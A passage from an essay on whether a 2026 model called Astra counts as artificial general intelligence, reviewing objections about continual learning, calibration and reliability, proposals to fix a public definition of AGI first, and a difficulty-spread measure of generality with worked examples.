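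A separate objection concerns learning after training. Johnson reports that the four researchers consider "instant learning" an unfair requirement that industry leaders impose on machines but not on people. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a model to master a job in an hour, but many critics ask only that a model remember what it was told the day before, as a new employee usually does even if she learns slowly.

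Another commenter on Daily Nous offers what may be the best defence. Some people with neurological damage, such as those with Korsakoff's syndrome, have severe trouble forming new memories, but he does not think this stops them from being generally intelligent. If he is right, a model does not need to retain new knowledge to have general intelligence. But the four researchers started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A person who cannot form new memories cannot do many of those tasks, including learning most new jobs. Whether that person can still do "almost all" of them depends on how one counts the tasks.

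### Reliability and the wider meaning of AGI

Models confidently state false information, but the four researchers point out that people also have false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge is weak. This would make her much safer to rely on than an equally accurate model whose doubts are unrelated to its errors. Suppose each gives 100 answers, gets ten wrong and marks 15 as doubtful. If the professor's doubtful answers include nine of her ten errors, only one of her other 85 answers is wrong. About eight or nine of the model's other 85 would be wrong.

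In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus report a similar difference in a study of how people and models judge news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to remain confident. The researchers take this as a sign that similar answers came from different processes. They also argue that success on benchmarks does not guarantee reliable performance when conditions change.

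These findings are good reasons to supervise a model but weaker reasons to deny that it is intelligent, since plenty of intelligent people are overconfident. Some of the other evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite concerns automation and productivity and dates from 2023 to 2025, so it has little bearing on Astra.

They also accuse the four researchers of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as support. But that definition leaves out how an agent succeeds, so it doesn't support the complaint that models reach human-like answers by different means.

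The argument may also establish less than its authors want. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The first phrase can mean that a system is not confined to one kind of problem, while many people reserve the second for a machine that matches humans at every kind of task. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story makes a related objection, that the authors start with the tasks humans can do but call the comparison with humans a bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. The modest conclusion that language models have some general intelligence survives both objections. If it is true, it was true before September 2026, so Astra did not mark the arrival of general intelligence in this sense.

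### Agreeing on the definition first

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes that institutions settle what AGI means before they judge whether somebody has built it. He argues that the main definitions measure different quantities, so further test results cannot be expected to end the dispute. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help the humans and the AI each get.

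His framework has five criteria for judging how suitable a definition is as a public standard. It also covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later. These questions matter because a declaration of AGI can affect company valuations, regulation and contracts.

He tried the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

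| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Could be certified |
| Levels of breadth and depth, as in Google DeepMind's scheme | Not certified |
| The range of human cognitive abilities | Not certified |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced labour |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague | No yes-or-no answer |

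The claim resembles the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues because it mentions a well-educated adult, but it replaces their requirement of all ten abilities with "many cognitive tasks," which is much easier to meet. His procedure is useful for exposing such substitutions. But he did all the selecting and scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and he acknowledges that others would need to apply the framework before anyone could call it validated.

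An agreed definition would prevent both sides from moving the threshold after seeing the results. Anyone making a claim about Astra could then specify the model and harness, the private tasks the system must attempt, whose performance is the standard and what score counts as success. Critics could show that such a claim was false, which they could not do with "AGI has arrived."

But an explicit definition can still be a poor one. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Huang that AGI would be a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AGI had already been achieved. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang noted Fridman had not said the company must last forever, and put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Unlike his September post,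 this claim had a definition, but Huang relied on a loophole in it and offered only a possibility, not a real company, as evidence.

Aguilera Briones does not claim to identify the true definition, and his framework cannot make people with different purposes agree on one. A labour ministry might reasonably choose an economic standard, while a psychologist might choose a range of cognitive abilities. Developers can also train for a fixed threshold, so an institution would have to keep the tasks secret or replace them without changing the standard.

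### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would avoid the argument about intelligence by measuring generality instead. Average performance across a range of tasks is not enough for them, because it can hide very different patterns of failure. They therefore also plot a system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Let ψ(h) be the success rate at difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. They define the spread S and take its inverse as a measure of generality:

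S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / S

A system that fails only on tasks beyond a certain difficulty has a small spread, so its generality is high. In this example, difficulty runs from 0 to 8, with the same number of tasks at every level.

| System | Tasks it solves | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 4, none above | 50% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
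| B | Half at every level | 50% | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| C | All | 100% | 6.5 | 0.15 |

The measure distinguishes A from B, although they have the same average. A is more predictable, because a user who knows how hard a task is can tell whether A can do it. But C gets the lowest generality score of the three even though it solves everything, because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with similar overall success, and testers would have to report the average beside it.

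Testers using this approach would describe Astra's nearly perfect mathematics and unreliable office work without asking whether either is a sign of intelligence. The approach would also suit a buyer, who needs to know what the system can do and how predictably it fails. Testers would still have to decide what makes a task difficult. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task. But a FrontierMath problem takes most people far more effort than a routine business task, and Astra's scores suggest that the reverse can be true for a machine.

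Testers would also have to decide how much each kind of task counts. If benchmark scores carried over perfectly to real work, Astra would average 0.8 × 41.4 + 0.2 × 97.6, or about 53%, in an office where 80% of tasks resembled AutomationBench and 20% resembled FrontierMath Tier 4. In a mathematics institute with the opposite mix, it would average about 86%. Testers would still have to choose a threshold for calling the model general. Such an average also doesn't measure learning unless they include tasks that the system has to learn as it goes.
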